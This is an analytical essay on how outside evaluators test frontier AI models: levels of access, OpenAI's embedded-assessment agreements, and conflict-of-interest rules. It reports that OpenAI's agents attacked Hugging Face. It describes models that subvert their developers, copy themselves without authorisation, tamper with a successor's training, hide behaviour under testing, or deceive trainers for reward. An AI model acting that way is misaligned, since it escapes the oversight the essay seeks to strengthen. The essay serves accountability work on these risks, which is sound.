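Outsiders can test an unreleased model only on terms that its developer accepts, and in September 2026 two leading companies promised much better terms. Anthropic pledged to take in embedded evaluators, who work inside a developer with its systems and staff, and to give them the same access as employees. On 12 September Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, also promised "employee-like access" at his company. According to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), he did so after OpenAI's AI agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and the details shook the field.

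"Employee-like" leaves a lot open, since a new recruit and a head of research can see very different things. Six days later, more than 100 people put their names to a stricter version in the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter from the group behind the AEF-1 standard. They want at least the following from every leading AI company:

- The evaluators are independent and have full editorial control. The developer does not own or govern them or do other significant business with them, and no payment depends on what they find.
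- Several organisations with different expertise take part, and they may say publicly where they disagree with each other or with the company's staff.
- Evaluators can publish their methods, findings, evidence and terms of access, and can speak to the company's board without a filter. The company may redact for a limited time only, and only to protect intellectual property, customers' information, privacy, security or public safety.
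- The company cannot retaliate against evaluators for reasonable methods or unflattering conclusions, and their funding continues in either case.
- Evaluators get the same access as the senior employees who do comparable risk assessments, including private conversations with relevant staff. The exceptions are for sensitive data about customers and other third parties.

The letter's signatories include the prominent AI researchers Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell, a member of METR's policy staff, and the head of Transluce, a non-profit that studies how AI models behave. All signed in a personal capacity. Evaluators benefit from wide access, so the letter is partly an opening position in a negotiation with developers.

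OpenAI published its own position on 22 September. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*, reports that the company named four areas for outside assessors to work on and seven principles for them to follow. One principle gives the company time to fix problems before publication. Software companies commonly ask for such a delay because attackers can exploit a flaw that is public but not yet repaired. This reason is weaker for findings about what a model did during training, which outsiders often can't exploit.

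### How a contract can set the method without naming one

An agreement might let an evaluator use any method to find out whether a model learned in training to hide its mistakes from users. The developer would then write none of the tasks or scoring rules, but the agreement's other terms could still determine most of the protocol.

The agreement might cover only one training run. If the model picked up the habit in an earlier run, the evaluator can observe the habit but can't find out where it came from. The developer might also provide only some of the checkpoints from that run. Suppose that it saved 50, that the habit is visible in three of them, and that the evaluator receives five at random. Even with a test that never misses, the chance of seeing the habit at all is

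$$1-\frac{45\times 44\times 43}{50\times 49\times 48}\approx 0.28$$

An evaluator with all 50 checkpoints would certainly find it. If the developer picks the five instead of drawing them at random, nobody outside the company can calculate the chance of finding it.

Limits on computing power reduce the number of attempts and the token budget, and both can change a score a great deal. A short engagement rules out experiments that involve retraining the model. An evaluator who can't talk to the engineers may spend half the engagement trying to find out when the reward was changed, which the engineers could have told them.

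A developer's review of a report before publication may affect which tests the evaluator chooses. An evaluator who expects the developer to remove transcripts has a reason to prefer tests that produce overall scores, even when a few transcripts would reveal more. If the developer will decide on next year's access after reading this year's report, the evaluator also has a reason to choose a less demanding method, even if nobody asks for one.

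Practical limits can restrict what evaluators test just as a contract can. After dealing with a problem in GPT-5.5's safeguards, OpenAI said outside red-teamers had confirmed that the launch version blocked every verified serious hacking jailbreak. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026), the British AI Security Institute could not properly test that version. Although the Institute has as much technical skill as any outside evaluator, the public had to rely on OpenAI's own account.

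### What each level of access rules out

Researchers often use "black-box access" to mean that an evaluator can only send a model prompts and read its answers, and "white-box access" to mean that the evaluator can also examine or change the model's internal workings. Both terms describe access to a finished model. Evaluators have since asked for access to the training process and to the company itself, which makes roughly four levels of access.

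| Level | What the evaluator can use | Tests it rules out |
|---|---|---|
| Black-box | Prompts and answers | Retraining the model; studying its internal computation |
| White-box | The finished model's internals | Tracing how training produced a behaviour; testing earlier versions |
| Training run | Checkpoints, training transcripts, rewards and datasets | Checking how the model behaves in daily use inside the company, and whether staff would notice a problem |
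| Employee-like | Also internal-use records, monitoring systems, code and staff | Few in principle, though missing records and lack of time still limit the work |

Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues against relying on tests of the finished model for three reasons. First, some of the worst risks may arise when a company uses a model internally, often long before release. A misaligned model, one that pursues aims its developer did not intend, might set up an unauthorised copy of itself or tamper with its successor's training. Second, many risks depend on the company's procedures, including whether its monitoring covers every place where staff use the model. Third, a model may recognise that it is being tested and behave differently. According to Apollo, tests of the finished model could not have caught the problem behind the Hugging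 Face attack, because it arose much earlier in development.

Access to training runs deals with part of this. In a training-run assessment, as Apollo Research calls it, the evaluator studies the training that leads up to a release, including how the developer responded to warning signs. If the final model behaves well, for example, the evaluator can look for an earlier checkpoint that behaved badly and ask what changed. Further training may have removed the bad behaviour or taught the model to hide it, and the final version could look the same either way. Apollo has an interest in the idea because it plans to carry out such assessments itself, but the argument about the two explanations still holds.

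An agreement can grant a high level of access but cover little of the company's work. An evaluator might, for example, see every reward from one training run and nothing from the next. The four levels are therefore a poor guide to an agreement unless the reader also knows its scope.

### Six days at OpenAI, a study of Anthropic, and Accenture

The amount of time evaluators have can by itself change their method, as the investigation of the Hugging Face attack shows. Two METR staff members and Ryan Greenblatt, of the non-profit Redwood Research, went to OpenAI to study what its agents had done. Mother Jones reports that OpenAI first gave them two days on site and later invited them back twice, for a total of six days.

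The team had much more material than it could read. Three people working eight hours a day for six days could read about 1,700 documents at five minutes each, if they did nothing else. The team acknowledged in its report that it "had to heavily delegate" the analysis to AI agents with worse judgment than human researchers. Greenblatt wrote afterwards that the agents' output was often wrong, overconfident or missing key details. Nobody appears to have told the team to work this way. With a few more weeks, it could have checked more of the agents' work by hand.

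METR published a different kind of assessment on 5 November, about how much AI speeds up Anthropic's research. Testing a model from outside can't answer that question, because the answer depends on what the company's staff do and how much of it they hand over to AI. Anthropic had announced in October that a METR team would get the kind of access employees have. According to NPR, a recent report on how Anthropic uses AI to speed up its development raised concern about how close the leading companies are to AI that builds its own successors without people. At least in this area, then, outsiders learned something that made the public more worried, on a subject where the company controls nearly all the evidence.

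Anthropic has a more conventional arrangement with Accenture. Tom's Guide reported that Anthropic pays the firm directly for its evaluation work. The Forum's signatories would accept such a fee if it did not depend on the findings, but they would object if the two companies also did other significant business together. Control of the method depends more on whether Accenture can choose its own tests.

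### OpenAI's agreements of November

On 16 November OpenAI announced agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, which specialises in interpretability, the study of what goes on inside AI models. The table lists them alongside the two earlier engagements.

| Engagement and time | Question, and who set it | Access | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR and Redwood at OpenAI: six days on site, summer 2026 | The agents' behaviour in the Hugging Face attack | Internal material on the attack, studied partly on site | Report in August |
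| METR at Anthropic: autumn 2026 | How much AI speeds up Anthropic's research | Employee-like access, as Anthropic announced in October | Report on 5 November |
| Apollo at OpenAI: six people for four months | Four claims about subversion, agreed with OpenAI | Selected models, checkpoints, training data and records; approved staff | OpenAI may ask for redactions; Apollo may explain their effect |
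| METR at OpenAI | Misaligned behaviour in one agreed training run; METR sets priorities within it | Checkpoints, transcripts and monitoring records from that run | After OpenAI removes confidential information |
| Transluce at OpenAI: six weeks from early December | Quality and coverage of OpenAI's own alignment tests | A handful of models, selected tests, transcripts and safety documents | OpenAI may ask for redactions, and nothing on internal-only models; Transluce may say if limits affected its conclusions |
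| Goodfire at OpenAI | Monitoring and debugging of training runs | Internal models and systems | Findings go mainly to OpenAI's researchers; Goodfire will also publish some |

The agreements allow evaluators much more working time than they had in the summer. Six Apollo staff working full time for four months would put in about 500 working days, compared with 18 for the Hugging Face team's visits. Transluce's six weeks are about 30 working days, more than the 20 that AEF-1 suggests are often needed.

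The kinds of work differ, however. Transluce mainly checks the quality of tests that OpenAI designed, which the Frontier Model Forum would call confirmation. It may also use some of its own tools and tests on the models it can access. Goodfire's work is closer to what the Forum calls supplementation, because it lends OpenAI a skill and reports mainly to OpenAI's researchers. The newsletter thezvi says this looks a lot like contract work. Only METR and Apollo mainly investigate OpenAI's models, and they have different amounts of freedom.

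### METR's freedom within one training run

METR's assessment covers OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a kind of training in which a model is rewarded for successful results. According to OpenAI's announcement, as quoted by thezvi, METR will "independently set assessment priorities" within that run and may revise its searches, analyses and elicitation experiments as it goes. This gives METR a meaningful degree of control over its methods. For example, if a METR researcher notices something odd in a transcript, the team can change its plan to investigate.

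In 2025 OpenAI already let outside teams apply their own methods, which OpenAI's *strengthening safety with external testing* calls open-ended testing. Under the new agreement, METR can also examine the training that produced a model. This gives METR a much closer view of one training run, but still within limits that need OpenAI's agreement.

In October, METR had published a proposal for broader assessments of unreleased models, which would look for the worst plausible outcomes of a developer's AI agents. According to Mother Jones, METR thought outside researchers should ideally see as much of a company's code and infrastructure as its own staff would need for the same research, including training code and simulation tools. METR had also asked to analyse internal incidents, giving the Hugging Face attack as an example. OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that the agreed scope is "less expansive"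 than this proposal, which "envisions a broad survey of misalignment".

The largest run is a sensible place to start, because any bad habits it produced are likely to matter most. But the public would learn little about other runs from a clean result. A smaller run might have used an unusual reward that taught the model to deceive, and METR would have no reason or right to examine it under this agreement. As with tests that developers write themselves, the limits mainly make favorable results less informative.

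OpenAI and METR also plan a second assessment, of the systems that monitor OpenAI's models. thezvi quotes OpenAI as saying that it should be broader than an earlier exercise, but that the two sides have not yet agreed on its scope. METR will therefore be negotiating access for the second assessment while still working on the first. This gives OpenAI an advantage that it may never use, but the Forum's signatories had such situations in mind when they asked for protection from retaliation.

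### Apollo's four claims

Apollo is investigating subversion, which means a model secretly working against its developers' intentions, for instance by weakening the controls on itself or its successors. In Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), the four subjects are open questions, such as whether training gives models an incentive to subvert. OpenAI's announcement turns the same four into reassuring claims for Apollo to assess:

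1. Training did not incentivise subversion.
2. Strong evaluations and red-teaming do not bring out subversion.
3. Models have not attempted subversion during internal use.
4. Reasoning behind subversion would be detectable.

Apollo can study the first claim fairly directly. UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety* reports, citing TechCrunch, that OpenAI will supply relevant code and datasets, reinforcement learning results with the rewards and available reasoning, and intermediate versions of models to question. Apollo can use these to look for cases where a model deceived its trainers and was rewarded for it.

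The second claim depends on what counts as a strong evaluation. A weak harness or a small token budget would make the claim easier to confirm, for the same reasons that either lowers scores on a hacking test. OpenAI says that Apollo will have the tools and computing power needed for independent testing, and it will be important who decides how much is needed.

The third claim is much harder to establish, because a single attempt would refute it. Infobae's *OpenAI incorporará investigadores externos para detectar si sus modelos de IA intentan* (2026) reports that Apollo's access covers only models, periods and questions agreed with OpenAI. If the agreed period ran from March to May, an attempt in June would fall outside the assessment. Apollo could then say only that it found no attempts in the part it examined. It would also have to search the raw records, because the flagged behaviour would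 not include anything OpenAI's monitoring systems had missed.

The third claim therefore depends on the fourth, because a lack of warnings is reassuring only if the monitoring would have caught an attempt. Apollo could test this by provoking subversion and checking whether OpenAI's systems detect it, though a model that subverts on request may reason more openly than one that does so unprompted.

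Apollo will publish one report on training incentives and another on evaluations, internal use and detectability. Both will list questions Apollo could not assess. For a claim like the third, readers may learn more from that list than from the verdict.

### Conversations with staff

An evaluator can learn where to look by talking to a company's engineers. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that employees "help you find your blind spots". She thought only two of the four organisations would really be allowed to talk to them. OpenAI's announcement is consistent with this, since it lists access to researchers who can provide context for Apollo and Transluce, but not for METR.

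OpenAI chooses which employees Apollo may speak to, although Apollo can suggest names. Apollo must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation with anyone else who approaches its team. This rule can help protect trade secrets, because not all employees know what they are allowed to share, and an outsider can easily draw out confidential information. But an engineer who wants to report that a manager ignored a warning is unlikely to do so if Apollo must first tell OpenAI.

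Apollo also can't publish information from a conversation with an OpenAI employee unless OpenAI formally attests that it is true or Apollo can establish the finding independently. If OpenAI declines to attest, Apollo may say so and explain how the refusal limits its conclusions.

Suppose an engineer tells Apollo that a model was rewarded for hiding errors, and that the team noticed but continued the training. OpenAI may confirm this, which would give the public stronger evidence than one employee's recollection. Apollo may instead find the rewards in the training records, if its agreement with OpenAI covers that model and period. If neither happens, readers will learn that OpenAI refused to confirm something, but perhaps not what it was.

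The rule can prevent mistakes, because engineers may be wrong about work they were not involved in, and engineers can speak more freely if their remarks won't be published right away. But it also lets OpenAI influence which evidence reaches the public. Say Apollo hears ten facts that it can't establish for itself, five reassuring and five worrying, and OpenAI confirms all the reassuring ones but only two of the worrying ones. Unless Apollo has a right to mention refusals, its report would contain just those seven facts. If it has that right, it can add that OpenAI declined to confirm three more, and a careful reader will be suspicious of the balance.

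According to Von Arx, none of the assessors can read the Slack messages that OpenAI's staff send each other. This matters a great deal when investigating how a company handled a warning, because people often write to colleagues about a problem long before it appears in a formal document. OpenAI replied to NPR that assessors can ask to talk to employees who have not been approved in advance, and that they have a way to obtain statements about what they learn informally.

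### Redactions and results that stay inside

Apollo Research's agreement with OpenAI lets OpenAI request the removal of confidential information, including the evidence behind a conclusion. OpenAI may not request a removal simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo may explain how the redactions affect its conclusions and readers' ability to judge them. Apollo calls these "meta-transparency" rights and considers them essential to the pilot.

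Such a right helps most when the explanation is specific. Readers who see "OpenAI removed the transcripts that support our second conclusion" know that they have to take that conclusion on trust, but they learn very little from "Some material was removed." In both cases, specialists outside the company can't check the reasoning, and a mistake by Apollo would be as hard to find as a concealment by OpenAI.

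The grounds for redaction are wider in Transluce's agreement than in the Forum's letter. The letter's signatories listed particular interests that could justify a redaction, such as privacy or security. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says that OpenAI can see the report before release and ask for the removal of intellectual property "and other non-public information". Almost everything an embedded evaluator sees is non-public, so OpenAI could ask for the removal of nearly any piece of evidence. However, Transluce keeps editorial control and may say publicly if the restrictions meaningfully affected its conclusions.

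Transluce also can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, though it will have access to at least one. If it found that OpenAI's tests catch deception well in three released models but badly in the internal one, it could publish only the three good results. This restriction is awkward for an embedded assessment, because the main reason to work inside a developer is to study what outsiders can't reach.

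Transluce will give its unredacted findings to the Safety and Security Committee, an oversight body of the OpenAI Foundation's board, so OpenAI's managers won't be the only ones to see them in full. Transluce can also take disputes about access or redactions to OpenAI's executives and the committee, or raise concerns with the committee directly. These terms meet much of what the Forum's signatories wanted on contact with boards. They protect the public only if the committee acts on what it reads, and outsiders may have no way of knowing whether it does.

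Transluce's agreement also lets its team request more access as the work proceeds, and OpenAI decides whether to grant it. Transluce will then tell readers what it requested, what OpenAI granted or refused, and how this affected the conclusions. OpenAI must approve the Transluce staff who take part, and may screen them for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest. Transluce takes no payment from OpenAI for the pilot, although OpenAI covers the computing costs.

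### Critics, dismissed staff and OpenAI's defence

Transluce says that its own access is not comparable to "employee-level" or "employee-like" access. thezvi welcomes the pilots and the choice of organisations, but notes that none of the four checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments. Transluce and OpenAI plan a follow-up in early 2027 that would come closer to such a check, because it would cover how test results inform decisions to release a model. It should last about eight weeks, but the details are not final.

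Some of the sharpest criticism came from three safety researchers whom OpenAI had recently dismissed. According to thezvi, all three had been closely involved with METR's report on the Hugging Face attack, and the stated reason for their dismissal was that they had inappropriately shared information in an outside safety collaboration. One of them, Tomek Korbak, had been OpenAI's technical contact for two of the outside investigators. He wrote on X that Altman's promise had been "an awkward overpromise that the company wants to quietly walk back". Another, Mikita Balesni, said he watched outside auditors negotiate for small improvements in access during his last week. He said that when he asked colleagues why the auditors had to negotiate after Altman's public commitment, nobody had a good answer.

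The dismissed employees had just lost their jobs and may judge OpenAI harshly, but Transluce's own announcement supports their main claim about the terms. The reason for the dismissals is harder to judge from outside. If OpenAI's account is right, it enforced a rule that any company with secrets needs. But even a justified dismissal can make other employees cautious, and staff who are unsure what they may tell an assessor have a strong reason to say as little as possible. thezvi points to this chilling effect while leaving open whether the dismissals were fair.

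OpenAI defends the programme as a first phase. Spokesperson Gaby Raila told NPR that no standards exist yet for embedded evaluations and that the company expects "to deepen these relationships over time". Lama Ahmad, who leads OpenAI's work on assurance, said assessors are getting deep access to the tools and models that matter most for the safety claims under examination. The company also says the assessors helped develop its procedures, which it describes as balancing deep access with needs such as security and confidentiality. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that OpenAI presents the assessments as support for its commitments under the White House Accord, a voluntary agreement between AI companies and the US government.

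Starting with limited access makes sense for a company that has never hosted outsiders in this way. A leaked checkpoint or training method could be valuable to rivals and dangerous if misused, and METR also works with several of OpenAI's competitors. Still, confidentiality is a better reason to limit what evaluators publish than to limit what they see. OpenAI already approves Transluce's staff, supplies their devices and has them work on its premises, so they could read much more without taking any of it off-site. The argument for expanding access gradually would also be stronger if OpenAI had said what the next steps are and when it will take them. It has given few details beyond the planned work with METR and Transluce.

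In November Apollo called its pilot with OpenAI an ambitious first step towards broader access, but by early December it was unhappy with the arrangement. Apollo says OpenAI has narrowed the work, according to EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026). According to Alex Meinke, who leads research at Apollo, OpenAI took the job to be limited to a single part of the training of a single model. Researchers at Nightingale think Apollo may be unable to reach a definitive result.

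If Meinke's description is accurate, Apollo could still test part of the first claim, about incentives in training. It could say very little about the third, because records from one stage of one model's training don't show how OpenAI's models behave when staff use them. These limits would exist even if nobody had changed a task or a scoring rule. Under the terms agreed in November, Apollo can at least describe them in its published reports.

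## Rules on conflicts of interest and on who pays

Developers can limit an evaluation by contract, but evaluators may also hold back on their own if they stand to gain from a developer's goodwill. A conflict of interest is a circumstance that creates a risk of bias, so an evaluator can have one without being biased or doing anything wrong. The definition is based on circumstances because outsiders can check them. They can find out that a tester owns shares in a developer, but they can rarely find out whether the shares led her to pick easier hacking tasks.

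### How a tie can affect a test

A fee gives an evaluator a reason to please a client who may buy again. Owning shares in a developer gives a tester a reason to want a successful launch, even if she never works for the developer again. Koivula and Tlaie point out that some skilled testers come from AI companies and usually have to wait before they can sell their shares. Former employees may also feel loyal to the company or have to judge their own earlier work, and people who hope for a job there have a reason to impress it. A spouse's shares or a sibling's job can have similar effects.

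Donors' holdings can create a less direct conflict of interest. If a donor's wealth is in a developer's shares, a damaging report may reduce that wealth, and an evaluator who needs a grant from the donor next year may be aware of this.

The hope of future access affects even evaluators that refuse fees, such as METR. According to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*, METR uses the access and tokens it gets from AI companies for research and engineering as well as for evaluations. A developer that withdrew them would therefore disrupt more than METR's evaluations.

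A shared outlook can bias a test even if nobody gains anything. Evaluators and developers who learned the subject in the same circles may agree that deception by AI matters more than bad medical advice, for example. Such an evaluator could write the whole protocol freely and still pick the question the developer would have picked. A rule against this is hard to write because a list of payments and past jobs won't reveal a shared outlook.

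Developers have their own definitions of independence. Anthropic wants evaluators who hold no equity in the company they evaluate and do not depend on it financially or operationally. Taken literally, the operational condition would exclude everyone who tests Anthropic's unreleased models, because Anthropic supplies those models.

### What AEF-1 requires

Evaluators have no uniform rules on conflicts of interest, NPR noted in September 2026. The closest is AEF-1, the AI Evaluator Forum's standard of minimum operating conditions for independent evaluations. Transluce's *Governance* page dates it to 4 December 2025 and describes it as a standard and checklist. Evaluators themselves wrote the standard. Transluce founded and chairs the Forum, and SecureBio says it helped develop AEF-1.

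SecureBio has adopted AEF-1 and describes how it meets the main requirements. The table combines SecureBio's description with the standard's clauses on control and conflicts of interest.

| Subject | Requirement, or how SecureBio meets it | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Access and resources | SecureBio asks for near-final snapshots and for versions without safety filters, and says publicly if its access was insufficient | Mostly disclosure |
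| Control (§2.2) | The developer has no organisational or financial control over the evaluator | Prohibition |
| Conflict policy (§2.3) | The evaluator publishes a conflict-of-interest policy and follows it | Procedure |
| Conflicts in a particular evaluation (§2.4) | The evaluator discloses them, including equity stakes and staff who also work for a developer | Disclosure |
| Freedom of analysis | SecureBio decides the methods and controls the analysis, interpretation and text | Protects the choice of method |
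| Transparency | SecureBio reports its tests, tools, settings, results and access | Disclosure |
| Sensitive information | Developers may identify confidential information but may not hide poor performance or unfavourable findings | Protects the report |

Only the commitment on freedom of analysis directly protects an evaluator's choice of method. The ban on control by the developer helps indirectly, since a company that runs an evaluator can overrule that choice. Under most of the remaining requirements, a weakness has to be disclosed to readers but not removed. If a developer gives SecureBio too little access, for instance, SecureBio has to say so, but the developer doesn't have to give it more.

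Freedom of analysis also matters less when the developer sets the conditions. SecureBio was free to choose its methods for OpenAI's Astra model, but it had four business days, so it could choose only quick ones. Similarly, an evaluator limited to one training run can meet the standard on methods without having any say over which run it studies.

The evaluator fills in the checklist about its own work, and some questions need only a yes or no answer. Medical authors declare their own interests in much the same way. Self-reporting depends on honesty and on the questions, because people tend to disclose what a form asks for.

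SecureBio also has rules that protect control of the method more than most of the disclosures do. It keeps some tasks entirely private and compares models' scores on those with their scores on the rest. When it runs its other private tests for developers, it withholds the solutions and scoring information. It reports overall statistics so that a company can't identify particular tasks and train for them. OpenAI, by contrast, owned the commissioned FrontierMath problems and had many of the solutions.

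### The billionaires behind the evaluators

*Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation*, by the researcher Joe Bak-Coleman (late November 2026), questions whether the Forum's twelve members are independent at all. He writes that billionaires who invest in AI companies also fund charities, that these charities fund evaluators, and that staff move between all of them. Much of the money, he says, comes from effective altruism, a philanthropic movement with a strong interest in existential risks. The chief executive of Guidelight, one of the evaluators he examines, previously advised OpenAI on policy and ran the AI programme at Longview Philanthropy, according to Guidelight's website.

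Bak-Coleman judges the members by a test from METR's conflict policy, which requires staff to write down any potential conflict in full and then consider whether publishing it would give a reasonable outsider "materially less trust in the assessment". He suggests imagining BP and Shell in place of the AI companies, with a charity between them and their inspectors, an arrangement in which few people would think the charity had removed the conflict.

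The comparison shows that there is a conflict, but not how large the risk of bias is. An oil shareholder who funds inspectors probably hopes for lenient ones, whereas some donors fund AI evaluators because they fear what the companies are building. Bak-Coleman expects such replies, including that former employees have sold their shares or changed their minds. He answers that his argument is about the structure and whether the public can trust it, whatever anyone intends. He is right that good intentions are no substitute for a visible separation. But he doesn't compare these groups' evaluations with other people's, so his evidence cannot show that the money has changed any results.

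### Five gaps in the standard

People involved in the Forum responded by pointing him to AEF-1. In early December, Bak-Coleman argued in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (2026) that the standard is full of loopholes. He noted that nearly all of its 39 references are about AI, although medicine has a large literature on conflicts of interest.

Bak-Coleman imagines a man who co-founds an AI company with his sister, gives her his shares and leaves to start an evaluation group. Their father has backed the company, and his charity funds the evaluation group. During the evaluation, the sister offers her brother a job with equity, and he worries that he would lose both the job and future invitations if he wrote a harsh report. Bak-Coleman says no specific question on the AEF-1 checklist would reveal any of these conflicts.

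**Recent and future jobs.** The checklist includes a question on whether evaluation staff "simultaneously work for the system provider or its direct competitors". Someone who left the developer last month, or who has a job offer from it, can truthfully answer no. Scientific journals normally require authors to declare past interests from a set period, which for *PNAS* is the 48 months before submission.

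Bak-Coleman found three examples in public documents. During METR's autumn study of Anthropic, one evaluator was discussing a job with the company. A contributor to METR's Frontier Risk Report, which covered OpenAI, had recently left OpenAI, and the report's checklist does not show this. A co-author of a Transluce report evaluating the behaviour of several models, including GPT-4o, had consulted for OpenAI and is listed as a contributor to GPT-4o's system card.

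The requirement in §2.4 is broader than the question on the form. Evaluators must have "clearly disclosed potential conflicts of interest relevant to the evaluation", and talks about a job with the developer surely qualify. METR apparently thought so too, because Bak-Coleman's source for the talks is the disclosure section of METR's own report. The gap is therefore mainly in the form, which an evasive evaluator can complete truthfully without mentioning such talks, even though a careful one will disclose them anyway. Adding a question about job talks, with a date range, would fix this.

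The case also shows why a conflict is not proof of bias. METR concluded that Anthropic's public risk report "overall understates the level of acceleration", as KSL reported, which hardly looks like a favour. (It is not obvious which answer Anthropic would have preferred, though. The company was about to sell shares to the public, and investors may like to hear that its models are improving quickly.)

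The standard bars developers from controlling their own evaluators, but not from controlling their rivals' evaluators. OpenAI could in principle control a firm that tests Anthropic, as long as the firm disclosed any equity stake. Bak-Coleman gives the example of Goodfire, one of OpenAI's four assessors. Anthropic invested in Goodfire in April 2025, but he says the public announcements don't show whether Anthropic has any control over it.

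Medicine is stricter here. The American Heart Association and the American College of Cardiology count an expert's tie to a company as relevant if the company makes a drug or device that competes with one under discussion. An expert with such a tie can join the discussion but can't vote on the recommendations the tie affects.

In its September letter, the AI Evaluator Forum set a stricter condition than in its standard, at least for embedded evaluators. It ruled out ownership or governance by any frontier AI company, which would include the developer's rivals. A rival's influence might well make results more alarming, so it threatens public safety less than the developer's own influence. But all developers may want lenient tests if harsh ones would lead to rules for the whole industry.

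**Relatives and colleagues.** In the invented case, the checklist does not cover the shares because they belong to the evaluator's sister. The general duty to disclose relevant conflicts would cover them here too, but the evaluator has to decide what is relevant.

Friendships are harder to regulate. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have "strong social ties" to AI company employees and that it works from Constellation, a shared research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that under the independence rules for accountants, METR would probably have to withdraw from evaluating Anthropic. He writes that accountants would generally count as conflicted if they had dated or lived with the people they were auditing. His post is an opinion piece, and METR's disclosure leaves out how close any of the ties are. METR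 could deal with much of the problem without withdrawing, by keeping the staff with the closest ties off the evaluation team.

**Future access.** Bak-Coleman says that AEF-1 cannot address evaluators' hope of being invited back. No disclosure rule can, because everyone who tests unreleased models by invitation has this conflict and would give the same answer to a checklist question about it. Financial auditors are in a better position because the law requires listed companies to have an audit, though a company can replace its auditor. Gyges complains that Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has over it.

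Finally, Bak-Coleman objects that donors can have undisclosed stakes in AI companies. The general clause on relevant conflicts might cover such a stake, but only if the evaluator knows about it.

Some members disclose more than the standard's minimum. Transluce's *Independence and Transparency Policy* commits it to publishing each year how much of its revenue comes from AI developers and their employees. In 2025, 6 per cent of its revenue came from the personal holdings of OpenAI employees and 32 per cent from those of Anthropic employees, all as unrestricted donations. It received nothing directly from the companies. Transluce also refuses money that would give a funder editorial control or prevent it from researching a particular field.

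These figures show a problem that would have been hidden if Transluce had said only that it takes no money from developers. Almost two-fifths of its revenue came from people at two companies whose models it might evaluate. Transluce is now assessing OpenAI as a client, and the larger share of that money came from employees of OpenAI's rival, so Bak-Coleman's complaint about competitors applies. Unrestricted gifts give donors no formal say over the work, but Transluce may still want the same people to give again next year.

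### If a ban leaves too few experts

The practical objection to strict rules is that few people can do this work, and many of them learned it at AI companies. Suppose 100 people can competently test whether a model can hack, and 50 of them worked for one of five leading developers in the past four years, ten at each. Excluding the recent staff of the developer under evaluation leaves 90 testers. Excluding its competitors' recent staff as well leaves 50. If a fifth of those have a close friend or relative at one of the companies, excluding them leaves 40. If half of the 40 work for organisations whose donors hold AI shares, excluding them leaves 20. Three projects the size of Apollo's six-person assessment of OpenAI, run at the same time, would need 18 of those 20.

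With these invented numbers, a ban that covers only the developer under evaluation excludes few people. The rule on competitors excludes four times as many, although that conflict is probably less dangerous.

Unskilled testers tend to make a model look safer than it is, which is the error that conflict-of-interest rules are supposed to prevent. A strict ban on testers with conflicts of interest could make this error more likely by replacing experts who might understate a danger with independent beginners who are almost certain to do so.

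The objection doesn't apply to disclosure, because disclosing a past job doesn't force anyone to leave a team. Several measures fall between disclosure and a complete ban, and each suits a different conflict.

A cooling-off period is the time that must pass between working for a company and evaluating it, or the other way round. The United States introduced one for auditors in the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, after the energy company Enron collapsed. An accounting firm may not audit a company whose chief executive or finance chief worked on that company's audit for the firm during the previous year. A similar rule for AI evaluators would reduce their incentive to please a developer they hope to work for. It would also make evaluation a less attractive career, because developers pay well and AI changes a lot in a year. If the *PNAS* period of 48 months became a ban, it would cover almost all the time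 since ChatGPT's launch, and so nearly the whole history of this work.

Recusal means that a person with a conflict stays out of particular decisions. The heart associations' rule would adapt well to AI. A former OpenAI engineer could explain how the company stores its training records, or what usually goes wrong with its tools, while colleagues without such ties choose the tasks, set the pass mark and write the conclusion. The team would keep the engineer's knowledge but leave framework authority to people without that conflict. Readers can check this only if they know who did what, so a list of names under "contributors" isn't enough.

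Rotation replaces the evaluator after a fixed period. Koivula and Tlaie recommend it for assessors who work with a single AI company, and model it on British rules for listed companies' auditors. Rotation gives evaluators less reason to hope for future access, since the rules forbid the developer from rewarding them with a renewal. However, each new team has to learn the developer's systems from the beginning. Because there are so few evaluators, the same two or three organisations might also take turns and expect to return.

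A public register would list evaluators' past employers, shares, funders and free access in a standard form. Bak-Coleman has built something similar with extensive help from AI, an interactive map of links between companies, charities and evaluators, but he says it is far from complete. An official register could reveal ties that a report's authors did not think relevant, and would be most useful for disclosing donors' stakes. It would also make private information about relatives and friends public, so it is better suited to recording money and jobs than personal relationships.

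### Four ways to pay

*Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) observes that outside evaluations today usually happen because a company agrees to them or commissions and pays for them. In both cases the company controls the terms. The main alternatives change who pays, and some also change who picks the evaluator.

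| Who pays | Who picks the evaluator | Conflict it reduces | Conflicts that remain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | Developer | None | Fees, repeat business, access |
| Donors | Usually the developer, by invitation | Fees | Donors' holdings, shared outlook, access |
| State | The state, if the developer must cooperate | Fees, donors' holdings | Political pressure, later jobs, voluntary access |
| Levy or pooled fund | The fund | One developer's fees and its choice of evaluator | Dependence on the industry, later jobs, access if voluntary |

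An advantage of having developers pay for evaluations is that the companies creating the risk bear the cost of checking it. Evaluators can limit the resulting conflict of interest with rules about the fee. SecureBio charges some companies for its costs and never accepts payment that depends on the result. Transluce had done no paid evaluations when it last updated its policy, but would disclose any it did. It would also require developers to disclose the payment whenever they used such an evaluation as evidence for a regulator or the public. These rules address the most direct incentive, a bonus for favorable results, but evaluators could still be swayed by the hope of repeat business.

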